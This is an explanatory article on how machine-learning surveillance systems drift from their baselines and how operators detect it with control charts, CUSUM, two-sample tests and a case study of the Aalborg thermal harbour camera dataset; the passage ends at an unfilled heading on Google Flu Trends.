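# How surveillance systems that keep learning drift from their baselines, and how operators detect it

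## How a learned surveillance system changes, and how a baseline reveals it

A surveillance system watches a stream of people, patients, transactions or machines and raises an alert when something looks wrong. Examples include a harbour camera system, a hospital's sepsis alarm, a bank's fraud filter and a health agency's flu monitor. Many of these systems now use machine learning. Engineers give a program many past cases, and the program fits a mathematical function, the model, to them, so nobody writes the rule for what counts as suspicious by hand. Such a system can pass its acceptance test and perform badly two years later without ever showing an error message. The people in front of the camera may behave differently, someone may have retrained the model, or a supplier may have replaced a part.

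When operators notice such changes, they do so by comparing the system with a baseline, a recorded sample of its inputs, outputs or error rates from a period that somebody judged acceptable. Drift is a lasting change in the inputs, outputs or accuracy relative to that baseline, so a single unusual day does not count.

### From sensor to response

Suppose a large car park has a camera system that looks for people breaking into vehicles. About 1,000 people pass through on a normal day. The system works in stages, and an operator can log something at each one.

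| Link | In the car park | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A camera films each visitor | Clips or a sample of them, brightness, outages, camera type and position |
| Model | A program processes the clip | Model version, training date, versions of the surrounding software |
| Score | A number from 0 to 1, higher for more suspicious | Every score, including the low ones |
| Threshold | The score above which the system raises an alert, say 0.1 | The value, with the date and author of each change |
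| Alert | A message on the guard's phone | Time, place, score, whether the message arrived |
| Human response | The guard ignores it, looks at the clip or walks over | The decision, the time it took, what the guard found |

The last row is easy to leave out. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and industry sources and counts the people who run a system and act on its output as part of the system. Most of the monitoring it found, however, focused on the model. The review divides a system into five layers. No source monitored all five, and eight monitored four, but one layer exists only in systems built on AI agents, so the shortfall is a little smaller than it sounds. An earlier review of 136 papers, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), describes a basic design in which a monitor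 copies the inputs and predictions and computes measures from them. Such a monitor would miss a guard who has started dismissing alerts unread, because those measures would stay the same.

### Deliberate and unintended change

Some changes are deliberate, as when the operator retrains the model on newer cases, moves the threshold or buys a different model. The operator knows when such a change was made and usually who made it, but may not know its side effects. Retraining is especially risky because it can change what a given threshold means. A model is well calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often the events occur. If the old model was well calibrated, about one in ten of the people who scored 0.1 really were tampering with a car. If the new model gives 0.1 to people of whom one in fifty is tampering, then even with the same threshold, the guard makes five times as many trips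 per thief at that score.

Other changes are unintended. They can happen when winter comes, visitors take up a new habit, the lens clouds over, or an upstream software update compresses the images more heavily. A system's outputs can also shape the data it later learns from, which creates a feedback loop. Predictive policing is the best-known example.

In *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a review of 94 studies, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) distinguish "natural" drift, caused by changes in the outside world, from "unnatural" drift, caused by faults in the data such as a changed format or a broken processing step. Retraining may be the right response to natural drift, but retraining on corrupt data builds the corruption into the model.

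In credit scoring, a change in measurement can look like a change in people. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a score that treats more than two credit enquiries in two months as a sign of high risk. A new lender enters the market and runs an enquiry on the whole population for its advertising. Every potential customer now has an extra enquiry on file and looks riskier, although the actual risk has not changed. Banks cannot distinguish this from a real change in clientele using their stability statistics alone, so someone has to find out about the new lender.

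### Input drift and concept drift

Write X for what the system receives and Y for the true answer, which in the car park is whether the person was in fact breaking into a car. P(X) describes how often each kind of input turns up. P(Y|X), "the probability of Y given X", describes how often the answer is yes when the input looks a certain way. Multiplied together they describe the whole process:

P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) · P(X)

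Any drift in the process must therefore change at least one of the two factors. Input drift is a change in P(X), and concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), that is, in what the inputs mean. Seldon's *Drift Detection*, the documentation for a drift-detection software library, uses "input drift" only for cases where P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not, but in practice the two often change together.

The car park's operator recorded the baseline in June, when 30% of the clips were dark. In December, 60% were dark, so P(X) had changed a good deal. P(Y|X) had not changed, because a person trying door handles in the dark was as likely to be a thief in December as in June. The model may still do worse in December if its training data held few dark clips, or it may perform as well as before.

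Suppose thieves discover that people ignore anyone in a high-visibility vest. In the baseline period, about 40 visitors a day wore one, nearly all of them contractors, and one wearer in 1,000 was a thief. Afterwards, 42 visitors a day wear one, and two of them are thieves, or one in 21. The share of visitors wearing vests has risen only from 4.0% to 4.2%, too little to stand out, but the chance that a wearer is a thief has risen almost fiftyfold. This kind of change, called concept drift, is barely visible in the inputs.

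To find it, the operator needs ground truth, the true answer for a case, established independently of the system. In a car park, this comes from the driver who returns to a broken window and reports it. Fraud and malware detectors often get true answers late, and some systems get almost none.

In disease surveillance, both factors can shift for one underlying reason, as Seldon's page explains with an example from the research literature. During an outbreak, pneumonia becomes more common, so P(Y) rises, but its symptoms stay the same. More patients arrive with coughs, and each of them is more likely to have pneumonia. A model that learned the old odds will understate the risk for everybody.

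Concept drift was the property monitored least often in the 94 sources that Naveed and Pasquini's team reviewed, with only two addressing it. That count probably overstates the neglect a little, because many more sources tracked predictive performance, and concept drift usually causes a drop in accuracy. But measuring accuracy requires ground truth, and 15 of the sources listed missing or late ground truth as a problem.

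Drift also differs in its timing. It is sudden when somebody knocks the camera, and gradual when the lens clouds over or thieves copy the vest trick from each other. Recurring drift goes away and comes back, as winter does. *What Changed?* (2026) shows recurring drift in a set of insect-sensor recordings with known change points. Its method compared stretches of the recordings with one another, and three that were far apart in time came out nearly the same because the temperature had returned to a similar level. An operator who retrains at each such change will keep retraining all year in response to temperature. Nine of the sources in the 2026 review report that they cannot reliably tell drift from seasonal variation and noise.

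### What belongs in a baseline log

A log that holds only alerts is cheap, and nearly useless as a baseline. It has no record of the people whom the system let pass, so it cannot show that the system has begun to let more of them pass. A usable log contains the following:

- the inputs, or a random sample of them
- all scores, and the alerts that followed
- the model version and the threshold in force at the time
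- the operators' decisions
- context, such as weather, season, building works or a public holiday.

An operator that stores past inputs can replay them through a new version of the system and compare its outputs with those recorded originally. Both versions receive the same inputs, so any difference in the outputs comes from the system. A sample is often enough. With 1,000 randomly chosen clips, the operator can estimate the share of dark ones to within about three percentage points. Storing film of people raises problems of privacy and data governance, which ten sources in the 2026 review name as an obstacle to monitoring.

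Operators should log each score individually, because changes that cancel out don't show up in an average. Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that two attributes of a bank's customers can shift at once, one raising the estimated risk and the other lowering it, leaving the average unchanged. An analyst who watches only the average will wrongly conclude that the population is stable.

Version numbers and thresholds in the log let the operator separate deliberate changes from other changes. If alerts double on the night of a software release, the release is the first cause to check. The guard's decisions are often the closest available substitute for ground truth, but they exist only for people who set off an alert, so they don't reveal a thief who scored 0.03. If someone also reviews a small random sample of low-scoring clips, the operator can roughly estimate what the system misses.

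Engineers need context to explain a statistical signal. Leest and colleagues give the example of a website that predicts which customers will leave. Page visits by younger users suddenly drop, and the monitor raises an alarm. If a marketing campaign has brought in older shoppers for a week, the engineer should wait. If a competitor's sale has drawn younger shoppers away, the model needs retraining. If someone has changed a data format and the numbers are wrong, the error needs to be repaired. The alarm looks identical in all three cases, so the engineer can tell them apart only by using the campaign calendar, the error logs and some knowledge of the market. The review found that organisations often keep that knowledge in chat threads and private notes.

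Operators also have to choose what to compare today's data with. A fixed baseline stays the same until someone deliberately replaces it, so a slow decline remains visible, but seasonal changes and harmless shifts in people's habits also set off alarms. A moving baseline, recomputed from recent data such as the last 30 days, adjusts to those changes, but it can also adjust to a slow decline and hide it.

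### Control charts and CUSUM

A control chart, long used in factories, plots a measurement over time with limits that trigger an investigation when crossed. The simplest kind, the three-sigma chart, takes the mean and standard deviation from the baseline and sets its limits three standard deviations above and below the mean. Each point is checked separately, so a small, lasting shift can stay within the limits for months, even though a large jump is obvious immediately.

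CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a control chart that adds up small deviations, so that a lasting small shift eventually triggers an alarm. The one-sided version, which looks for increases, is

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − m − k)

with an alarm when S_t exceeds h. Here x_t is the measurement at time t and m is the baseline mean. The allowance k is the amount of excess that the chart forgives each time. The sum starts at zero and cannot fall below it, so a quiet year does not build up credit against a later rise.

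Suppose the car park's baseline is 20 alerts a day, with a standard deviation of 4. Most of those alerts are false, so the daily count tracks the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that trigger an alert. A common choice is to set k to half a standard deviation and h to five standard deviations, which gives k = 2 and h = 20. Each day the operator subtracts 22 (the baseline plus k) from the count and adds the result to the running sum.

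| Day | Alerts | Alerts − 22 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | 19 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 26 | +4 | 4 |
| 4 | 25 | +3 | 7 |
| 5 | 24 | +2 | 9 |
| 6 | 27 | +5 | 14 |
| 7 | 25 | +3 | 17 |
| 8 | 28 | +6 | 23 |

On day 2 the sum would have been −2, so it is set to zero. On day 8 it reaches 23, passing the threshold of 20, and the alarm sounds. The three-sigma limits for the same data are 8 and 32, and no day's count comes near either. The sum also gives a rough date and size for the change. It was last at zero on day 2, so the rise probably began on day 3. Dividing 23 by the six days from day 3 to day 8 gives 3.8, and adding back the 22 subtracted each day gives a new level of about 26 alerts a day.

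A second sum, with m − k − x_t in place of x_t − m − k, detects decreases, and running both sums makes a two-sided CUSUM. In surveillance, decreases deserve at least as much attention as increases. The guard will complain about extra alerts, but a fall in alerts may mean that the system is missing thieves, and nobody complains about that until after a break-in.

The usual measure of how much the adding-up helps is the average run length, the average number of observations before a chart signals. When a shift has occurred, this is the average detection delay, counted from the start of the change to the alarm, and when nothing has changed, it is the average wait for a false alarm. The figures below compare a three-sigma chart with a two-sided CUSUM at k = 0.5 and h = 5, both in standard deviations. The quarter-sigma row comes from JMP, a maker of statistics software, and the rest come from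 *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, part of an online statistics textbook.

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Three-sigma chart | Two-sided CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

A CUSUM chart detects a shift of half a standard deviation after about 38 observations, compared with about 155 for a three-sigma chart. With one measurement a day, that is a little over five weeks instead of five months. The three-sigma chart is slightly faster for large shifts, and according to the textbook, people often run the two side by side. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how medical AI degrades, also recommends CUSUM for subtle and gradual change.

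The method carries over to learned systems with little adaptation. In *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis*, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026) applied it to a model that looks for breast cancer in mammograms. The chart tracked the share of examinations that the model called negative. It detected an abrupt shift of 1.5 standard deviations after five days on average, with about 293 days between false alarms. The share of negatives can be computed without ground truth, but it also rises if the clinic starts to receive healthier patients, in which case the model may be working as it should.

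### A thousand measures a day

Both charts raise false alarms, one every 370 observations for a three-sigma chart and one every 465 for a CUSUM chart. That is tolerable for a single chart, but an operator with 50 cameras may want to follow the mean score, the alert count, the brightness and a dozen other things for each, and the total soon reaches 1,000 measures. With one reading of each per day and no drift anywhere, three-sigma charts would raise an average of 1,000 / 370 = 2.7 false alarms a day, and CUSUM charts 1,000 / 465 = 2.1. That is between 780 and 990 a year. Someone has to look into each, and after a few months people stop looking. Leest and colleagues list alert fatigue among the three main difficulties that practitioners report.

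If anything, the calculation overstates how well the charts perform. It assumes that readings follow a bell curve, that the baseline mean and standard deviation are known exactly, and that days are independent of each other. A rainy week breaks the last assumption because it pushes readings in the same direction for several days, and a CUSUM adds them up just as it would a real shift.

Raising h reduces false alarms but delays detection, so the right setting depends on what the system guards. Suppose the team will accept one false alarm a week over all 1,000 measures. Each chart can then give one false alarm every 7,000 days, which by a standard approximation requires raising h from 5 to about 7.7. With k at half a standard deviation, the average delay in detecting a half-sigma shift is close to (h + 1.17)², or 38 days at the old setting and 79 at the new one. The change cuts false alarms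 from about two a day to one a week, but leaves drift of this size undetected for about six more weeks.

*KAISEN* (2026), a tool for auditing whether clinical risk models treat patient groups alike, shows how poorly a ready-made alarm threshold works across different settings. In 48 test runs with artificial drift, none of the three thresholds it tried caught the drift every time. At the middle threshold, the chart missed the drift in eight runs and raised 27 false alarms, all in five runs. *KAISEN* recommends no default threshold, but rather that the operator fix a tolerable false alarm rate in advance, tune the chart on drift-free data from the place where the system will run, and retune it when the population changes. *AIM-CU*, a CUSUM tool for clinical AI, also starts with an acceptable false alarm rate, from which it computes the chart's settings and then the expected detection delay.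 The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, has a research programme on the wider problem. Its *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* describes this work as detecting changes in inputs, monitoring outputs and finding the causes.

### Comparing two samples

A chart tracks one number, but operators often want to compare whole distributions, such as all of June's scores with all of December's. Statisticians call this a two-sample comparison, and two measures of difference are widely used.

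The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance starts from the share of cases at or below each value. If 70% of the June scores lie at or below 0.03, and 62% of the December scores do, the gap at 0.03 is 8 percentage points. The distance is the largest such gap anywhere on the scale:

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

where F₁(x) and F₂(x) are the two shares at the value x. D runs from 0 for identical samples to 1 for samples that do not overlap.

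The population stability index, or PSI, comes from credit scoring. The analyst sorts the cases into bins and adds up (p − q) · ln(p / q) over all bins, where q is a bin's share of the cases in the baseline and p is its share now. By the usual rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means stability and a value above 0.25 means a substantial change. Du Pisanie and colleagues remark that such rules are hard to justify statistically.

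Drift detectors can also fail badly on small samples. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring in which each day's cases came from the baseline itself, so any alarm was false. With 50 cases a day, the population stability index (PSI) exceeded the alarm limit of 0.2 on all 30 days. It did so on 29 days with 100 cases, about 12 with 150, fewer than two with 200, and none with 300. Small samples cause false alarms because 50 cases in ten bins average only five per bin, and chance alone will turn five into three or eight.

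Large samples cause the opposite problem. A significance test checks whether a difference is larger than chance would readily produce, and smaller differences pass as the amount of data grows. To be significant at the usual 5% level, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance must exceed about 0.061 with 1,000 cases in each sample, but only about 0.006 with 100,000. A busy camera network collects that many cases in a day, so almost any two weeks of the year will show statistically significant differences.

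Running many tests at once multiplies false alarms, as it does with charts. A thousand tests at the 5% level yield about 50 false alarms on a day when nothing has changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which leaves 0.005% for each. According to Seldon's documentation, this is too strict when the measures are related, as they usually are. Testing each measure separately can also miss a change in how the measures relate. For example, vests can shift from daytime to night while the overall mix of hours and the overall mix of clothing stay the same, and only a test of the two together will detect the shift.

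Comparing blocks of data also takes time, since each block has to fill up first. *What Changed?* proposes a method of this type but reports that, on an artificial data stream with abrupt changes, a rival monitor that updates after every case raised its alarm within 34 to 51 cases, much faster than any block comparison. The two approaches can be combined. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* cites a study of COVID-19 audio recordings that repeatedly computed a distance between samples and ran a CUSUM on the results.

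### When a difference does harm

None of these measures shows whether the system has become worse at its job. In the car park, the December darkness raises the share of dark clips from 30% to 60%, for a PSI of 0.38, far above the threshold for a substantial change, but the model may still be handling dark clips well. The thieves in vests who are breaking the windows raise the share of vests only from 4.0% to 4.2%, for a PSI of about 0.0001.

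Published results also suggest that the size of a shift is an unreliable guide to the harm it does. Tonguz and Taschin (2025), in *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning*, trained a program to run the traffic lights at a simulated Utah intersection, then changed the traffic. Travel times could be about 50% longer at a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of only 0.02, which would not be statistically significant with 1,000 cases in each sample. *Severe but Harmless* (2026) collects studies in which the size of a shift did not consistently track the loss of accuracy. It cites one study of forecasting models that found a correlation above 0.60 between the two, but that study compared datasets, whereas an operator needs to rank shifts within a single deployment. *DriftGuard* (2026) makes the same point about moderating abusive text, where a detectable shift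 may not affect the harmful material at all.

One response is to define harm by measured accuracy. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, counts a shift as harmful only if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points, and treats any alarm on a milder shift as false. That threshold is the smallest drop its test could distinguish from sampling noise with 1,280 cases. The definition is clear, but it counts a shift as benign whenever the sample is too small to show damage, even if accuracy fell by four points, a loss few hospitals would call benign.

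*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes testing for a shift in the data and, if there is one, testing separately whether performance has fallen. This works well for winter darkness. The input test detects the shift, and someone then checks a few hundred dark clips against the correct answers to find out whether performance has fallen. The method fails for the vests if only the inputs are tested, because that test detects no shift and the performance check never starts. Detecting concept drift requires a regular supply of correct answers, even when nothing looks unusual.

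It is uncertain how well these monitoring methods work outside the laboratory. Of the 78 sources in the 2026 review that present a monitoring method or tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation (most of these were vendors' websites), 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and nine reported an evaluation on a system in live use.

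## A harbour camera in Aalborg across the seasons

Researchers filmed the same stretch of quay on the harbour front in Aalborg, a city in northern Denmark, with one fixed thermal camera from winter into summer. Few public video collections cover such a long period. In *Seasons in Drift*, Nikolov, Philipsen and colleagues (2021) released the footage as the Long-term Thermal Drift dataset and tested six models on it.

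The dataset contains a two-minute clip for every half hour, which comes to 96 minutes a day and 298 hours in all. The camera filmed from May to September 2020 and again from January to May 2021, so the dataset's eight months, January to August, were not recorded in calendar order. Each clip has a time stamp and matching weather records from the Danish Meteorological Institute, which measures temperature, humidity, rain, wind and sunshine every ten minutes.

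A thermal camera records heat radiation, so its picture changes with the season even when the scene stays the same. In February a person is usually warmer than their surroundings and appears as a bright figure against a dark background. In summer the sun can heat the paving until the contrast fades or reverses. Fog weakens the radiation before it reaches the lens, and puddles reflect it.

Nikolov and colleagues call all of this concept drift. Under the definitions used here, most of it is input drift, because a figure is still a person whether it appears bright in February or dark in August. The meaning of small patches of the picture can also change, since a bright spot that was nearly always a person in winter may be a sun-warmed bollard in July.

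### Why short recordings hide seasonal drift

Researchers usually test video models on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of footage with known answers. Among the well-known benchmarks for stationary cameras, Avenue has half an hour of video, UCSD about three hours and ShanghaiTech Campus under four. ADOC covers a single day, and MEVA's 144 hours all come from a three-week period. If the training and test clips come from the same week, a model that works only at that week's temperatures can still get a perfect score.

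More hours of footage do not necessarily make gradual change visible. One 128-hour collection consists of internet clips, none of which follows one place for long enough to show it. Two driving datasets span a year, but their cameras move, so the effect of a new street is hard to separate from the effect of a new season. Short recordings also don't show normal variation, so an operator with one day of footage cannot tell whether a rise in errors at dusk is part of the daily cycle or the start of a lasting change.

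### February's models in April and August

The models in the 2021 experiment are now outdated, but few other experiments show the effect so clearly. The researchers trained each model on footage from February, the coldest month, and tested it on footage from January (also cold), April (moderate) and August (the warmest).

Two of the models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, look for people. Each draws a box around every person it finds and gives the box a confidence score. The researchers graded them by mAP50, mean average precision at 50% overlap. A box counts as correct if its overlap with a hand-drawn box is at least half of the total area the two cover. Lowering the confidence threshold step by step produces a curve of precision (the share of boxes that are correct) against recall (the share of people found), and average precision is the area under that curve. "Mean" refers to averaging over kinds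 of object, but this test had only one. A perfect detector scores 1. Because the score combines precision and recall, 0.793 does not mean that the detector finds 79% of the people.

The other models rebuild or predict images, and for them a lower figure is better.

| Model trained on February | January | April | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, mAP50 | 0.793 | 0.486 | 0.483 |
| Faster R-CNN, mAP50 | 0.640 | 0.256 | 0.318 |
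| Simple autoencoder, error | 0.0042 | 0.0109 | 0.0147 |
| MNAD, reconstructing, error | 0.0015 | 0.0041 | 0.0048 |
| MNAD, predicting, error | 0.0007 | 0.0006 | 0.0007 |

YOLOv5 scored almost two fifths lower in April than in January. April averaged 4.5 °C, five degrees warmer than February, and August averaged 16.9 °C, but YOLOv5 did no worse in August than in April, and Faster R-CNN did better. The August footage dates from 2020, half a year before the training data, so the table compares seasons rather than tracking a system as it ages.

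The tests were small because somebody had to draw every box by hand. Each detector was trained on 100 images and tested on 100 from each test month. The researchers picked frames as far apart as possible in time and temperature, which gives unusual hours more weight than a random sample would. The choice of training images also made a considerable difference. With 100 images from the single coldest day, YOLOv5 scored 0.539 in April; with 100 from that week, 0.454; with 100 from the whole month, 0.486. Nikolov and colleagues conclude that wider sampling gave better and more stable models throughout, but in their own figures both people detectors scored highest in all three test months when trained on the single day. A difference of 0.08 may therefore be due to chance, though chance is a much less plausible explanation for a fall of 0.3.

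### Reconstruction error

Measuring mAP50 requires hand-drawn boxes, which are ground truth, and a working camera system has none unless someone makes them. An autoencoder offers a signal that needs no labels. It is a model that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from the code. Because the code is too short to hold everything, training teaches the model to keep what is typical of its training images. An unfamiliar image comes back distorted, and the reconstruction error measures by how much:

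E = (1/N) · Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

where xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, x̂ᵢ is its brightness in the rebuilt image, and N is the number of pixels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, the simple autoencoder's errors correspond to a typical miss of about 6% of the full range in January, 10% in April and 12% in August.

Sampling from a longer period clearly helped the autoencoder here. Every February training set had 5,000 frames, but the April error was 0.0202 after training on frames from one day and 0.0109 after training on frames from across the whole month.

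The error reflects how unfamiliar the picture is, which is only loosely related to how well another model performs. Between April and August, the error rose by another 35%, while YOLOv5's score stayed the same. An operator who used the error to estimate lost detections would have reported a further decline that did not happen.

MNAD, a detector of unusual behaviour, came in two versions. One reconstructs the current frame, and its error tripled between January and August. The other predicts the next frame from the previous four, and its error stayed flat all year. The researchers attribute this to the second version's skip connections, shortcuts that carry fine detail past the compression step and let it reproduce the background almost perfectly. The input frames also help, because snow on the quay appears in all four and the model can copy it into the fifth even if its training data contained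 none. In effect, the model compares each frame with a very short moving baseline.

The detector's error did respond to movement, with a correlation of 0.68 with activity in the scene, against 0.27 for the simple autoencoder. That suits a device for spotting sudden events, but it makes the error useless as a warning of seasonal drift. A flat error also doesn't prove that the detector still works. The experiment scored no labelled anomalies, so it didn't test whether the detector would notice a person falling into the water as readily in August as in February.

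### From outliers to an alarm on 5 March

Nikolov and colleagues then built a drift detector around the simple autoencoder, the model most sensitive to change. It works as follows:

1. Train the autoencoder on February's footage and record its error on those images.
2. Attach three more values to each error: the temperature, the humidity, and whether it was day or night.
3. Train two outlier detectors on the February records. An isolation forest splits the data at random, over and over, and counts how many splits it takes to separate one record from the rest; an odd record comes loose after only a few. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around most of the training records and treats whatever lies outside as an outlier.
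4. Run both over every day in the dataset and look for days with many outliers according to both.
5. Take the first large concentration of outliers over seven consecutive days as the start of drift.

This rule flagged 5 March. If that was the first of the seven days, a live system could not have raised its alarm before 11 March, so the rule builds in some delay. The seven-day requirement prevents a single unusual day from triggering an alarm, much as CUSUM needs several raised readings before it signals.

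However, three of the detector's four inputs do not depend on the camera. The average temperature rose from −0.5 °C in February to 3.8 °C in March, so readings from a thermometer and a clock alone might have triggered an alarm in early March. The researchers did not run the detector without the weather data or without the reconstruction error, and either test would have shown what the autoencoder contributed. They also give no false alarm rate, and one change from winter to spring at one harbour is too little data to estimate one well.

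### March data, or simply more data

After the alarm, the researchers added a week of footage starting after 5 March to the February data and retrained. YOLOv5's April score rose from 0.486 to 0.664, and its August score from 0.483 to 0.611. They report an average improvement of 25% across all the models they retrained, and present this retraining as a way to reduce the damage from drift.

Retraining also doubled the amount of training data, from 100 images to 200 for YOLOv5 and from 5,000 frames to 10,000 for the image-rebuilding models. No run added the same amount of extra February footage instead, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of using March footage from the effect of having more data. No run added a randomly chosen week from the spring either, which would have tested whether the date chosen by the detector was better than a random one.

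January offers a partial check, because it was as cold as February and had not drifted much. If the March images helped only by covering new conditions, January's score should have barely changed, but it rose from 0.793 to 0.869. Retraining closed 37% of the gap to a perfect score in January, 35% in April and 25% in August, roughly as expected if more data helped everywhere. The reconstructing version of MNAD shows the same pattern, with its error falling by 60% in January and 63% in April. The error of VQVAE2, a more elaborate autoencoder, fell by 5% in January and 15% in April, which fits better with the March images helping by covering new conditions.

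A later competition on an extended version of the dataset comes closer to the missing experiment. *ChaLearn LAP Seasons in Drift Challenge* (Johansen, Jacques Junior and colleagues, 2023) reports scores for models trained on one day, one week or all of February. On a stricter measure than mAP50, the organisers' own YOLOv5 model scored 0.115 in April after training on a day of data, 0.201 after a week and 0.204 after the month. Extra February footage improved the April score a great deal when the model had very little data, but hardly at all once it had a week's worth. The 2021 detectors were short of data, with only 100 images, although those images came from all over the month. March footage probably accounts for some of the 0.178 gained in April, but nobody can work out how much from the published runs.

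One hundred labelled images were enough to reveal a drop of 0.3, and drawing boxes on that many is manageable for one person. An operator could label a new random sample every month to measure the harm directly instead of inferring it from the weather.

### Weather records as context

At Aalborg, the weather was a poor indicator of declining model performance. The simple autoencoder's error had a correlation of 0.68 with temperature, so a straight-line relationship accounts for about 46% of the variation (the square of the correlation). For YOLOv5's accuracy on individual images, the correlation was 0.26, which accounts for about 7%. In Granger tests, which check whether past values of one series help predict another, temperature helped predict the autoencoder's error in all three versions of the test but did not help predict Faster R-CNN's accuracy in any of them.

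The records are more useful for choosing what to compare. Suppose the autoencoder's error doubles on a March night. If the night was cold and dry, the operator can look up cold, dry nights in the February baseline. If the error was low on those nights, the weather is unlikely to be the cause, and someone should check for a dirty lens or a camera that has been knocked. If it was the first mild, foggy night since recording began, the baseline contains nothing comparable. The high error then shows only that the system is in conditions where no one has tested it, which is a reason to label some images from that night.

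A fixed correction for the weather would be risky, because the weather's effect on detection may not be stable. In the later competition, detection scores fell as temperature rose and improved as humidity rose. But in the 2021 data, April was the most humid month, at 97%, and one of the worst for both detectors.

### Detectors that keep learning

A detector can also learn continuously instead of being retrained after an alarm. In *Continual Learning for Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos* (2020), Doshi and Yilmaz use pretrained neural networks to turn footage into lists of features, such as how things move and what they look like. A statistical detector compares these features with stored examples of normal footage and adds up the evidence over time, much as CUSUM does. The operator adds snowy examples to the store so that the detector treats snow as normal. The networks need no retraining,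 and the older examples remain in the store, so the detector still recognises summer footage as normal.

The same mechanism can also lead the system to treat a hazard as normal. Suppose a stretch of railing on the quay breaks and people start to take a short cut along the water's edge. On the first evening this looks unlike anything in the store, and the alarm sounds. By the end of the week the guard is tired of the alerts and marks them as known. Once those frames enter the store as normal, the next person at the edge closely resembles several stored examples and triggers no alarm, even though the railing is still broken.

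Other detectors keep a summary of the normal scene and blend new footage into it, so the alarm fades gradually. If the summary moves 1% of the way towards each new clip, and a clip arrives every half hour, the difference caused by a barge sinking at its mooring halves after 69 clips, or about a day and a half. After a week, about 3% of it is left.

Operators can stop the detector from learning from any frame that sets off an alarm. It then keeps flagging the sunken barge, but it also keeps flagging the first snow, possibly until the thaw. The detector still learns changes gradual enough to stay below the alarm threshold, a weakness common to detectors that adapt to slow change. Continual updating does not always adapt a detector to the season, either. MNAD's memory keeps updating while the model is in use, yet the reconstruction version's error still tripled. It is safer to keep a frozen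 copy of the original detector and run it on the same clips. If the frozen copy still gives the broken railing a high score and the learning copy no longer does, a person can decide whether to accept the change.

### How much seasonal loss remains

The 2022 competition drew 184 registrations. Its organisers graded detectors month by month on people, bicycles, motorcycles and vehicles, giving more weight to months further from February. They averaged precision over ten overlap requirements, from 50% to 95%. This is severe for a distant camera because about 97% of the people in the footage cover less than 32 by 32 pixels. If a person's true box is 8 pixels wide and 16 high, a predicted box two pixels to one side has an overlap of only 60%, which meets the 50% requirement used for mAP50 but fails most of the stricter ones.

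| Month tested, after training on all of February | Winning team | Organisers' YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|
| January | 0.414 | 0.307 |
| March | 0.373 | 0.285 |
| April | 0.341 | 0.204 |
| May | 0.303 | 0.156 |
| June | 0.293 | 0.154 |
| July | 0.257 | 0.144 |
| August | 0.311 | 0.194 |
| September | 0.478 | 0.183 |

The winning team beat the organisers' model in every month, but its score fell 38% from January to July. Its September result, the highest of all, does not fit a steady decline with distance from February, and Johansen and colleagues do not explain it. Training on the full month of winter footage instead of one day added 0.109 to the team's January score but less than 0.03 in each of June, July and August. September was again the exception, with a gain of 0.182. Seasonal change hurt both leading teams despite their quite different designs, so the organisers concluded that the problem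 goes beyond the choice of detector. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) similarly finds, on other datasets, that the make-up of the training data affects performance more than the model's design does.

The dataset's successor, LTDv2, has more than a million frames and almost seven million annotations (Parola, Aakerberg and colleagues, 2025, *LTDv2*). A 2026 workshop on real-world surveillance used it for a new contest, which was to reward consistency over time as well as overall accuracy (RWS workshop, 2025, *Challenge*). Fourteen teams reached the final test, but *Robust Thermal Image Object Detection Challenge* (Johansen, Parola and colleagues, 2026) still reports failures that depended on the month.

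Zaben and Islam (2026), in *Seasonally Robust Thermal Object Detection*, measured the seasonal loss in a newer detector, YOLOv11m. They dropped the training tricks that alter colour, which make no sense for grey thermal images, and kept variations in brightness that mimic an ageing sensor or a warmer scene. The detector's weighted score on LTDv2 was 0.448, compared with 0.429 for the official baseline. Its mAP50 fell from 0.610 in February to 0.438 in April, a loss of 28%. YOLOv5 lost 39% between January and April in the 2021 experiment, but that test covered only people and used far less training data, so comparing the two percentages does not show how much detectors improved in five years.

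In *Robust Thermal Image Object Detection via Appearance-Guided Mixture of Experts*, Aakerberg, Nasrollahi and Moeslund (2026) try to adapt the model to current conditions by sending each image to whichever of several specialised networks best suit its general appearance. They report the highest peak accuracy on LTDv2 and a more consistent ranking from month to month. A consistent ranking is a weaker result than a consistent score, because a detector can rank first every month and still find far fewer people in April.

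All these results come from one camera and, it seems, from one set of recordings. The version extended for the 2022 competition was filmed between May 2020 and April 2021. Aalborg University counts 1,069,247 annotated frames and 6,868,067 boxes in it, and the published totals for LTDv2 match. The footage contains only one February, so it cannot show whether a model that has learned one full year at the harbour would still perform well in the next.

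## Google Flu Trends and the official counts it was checked against

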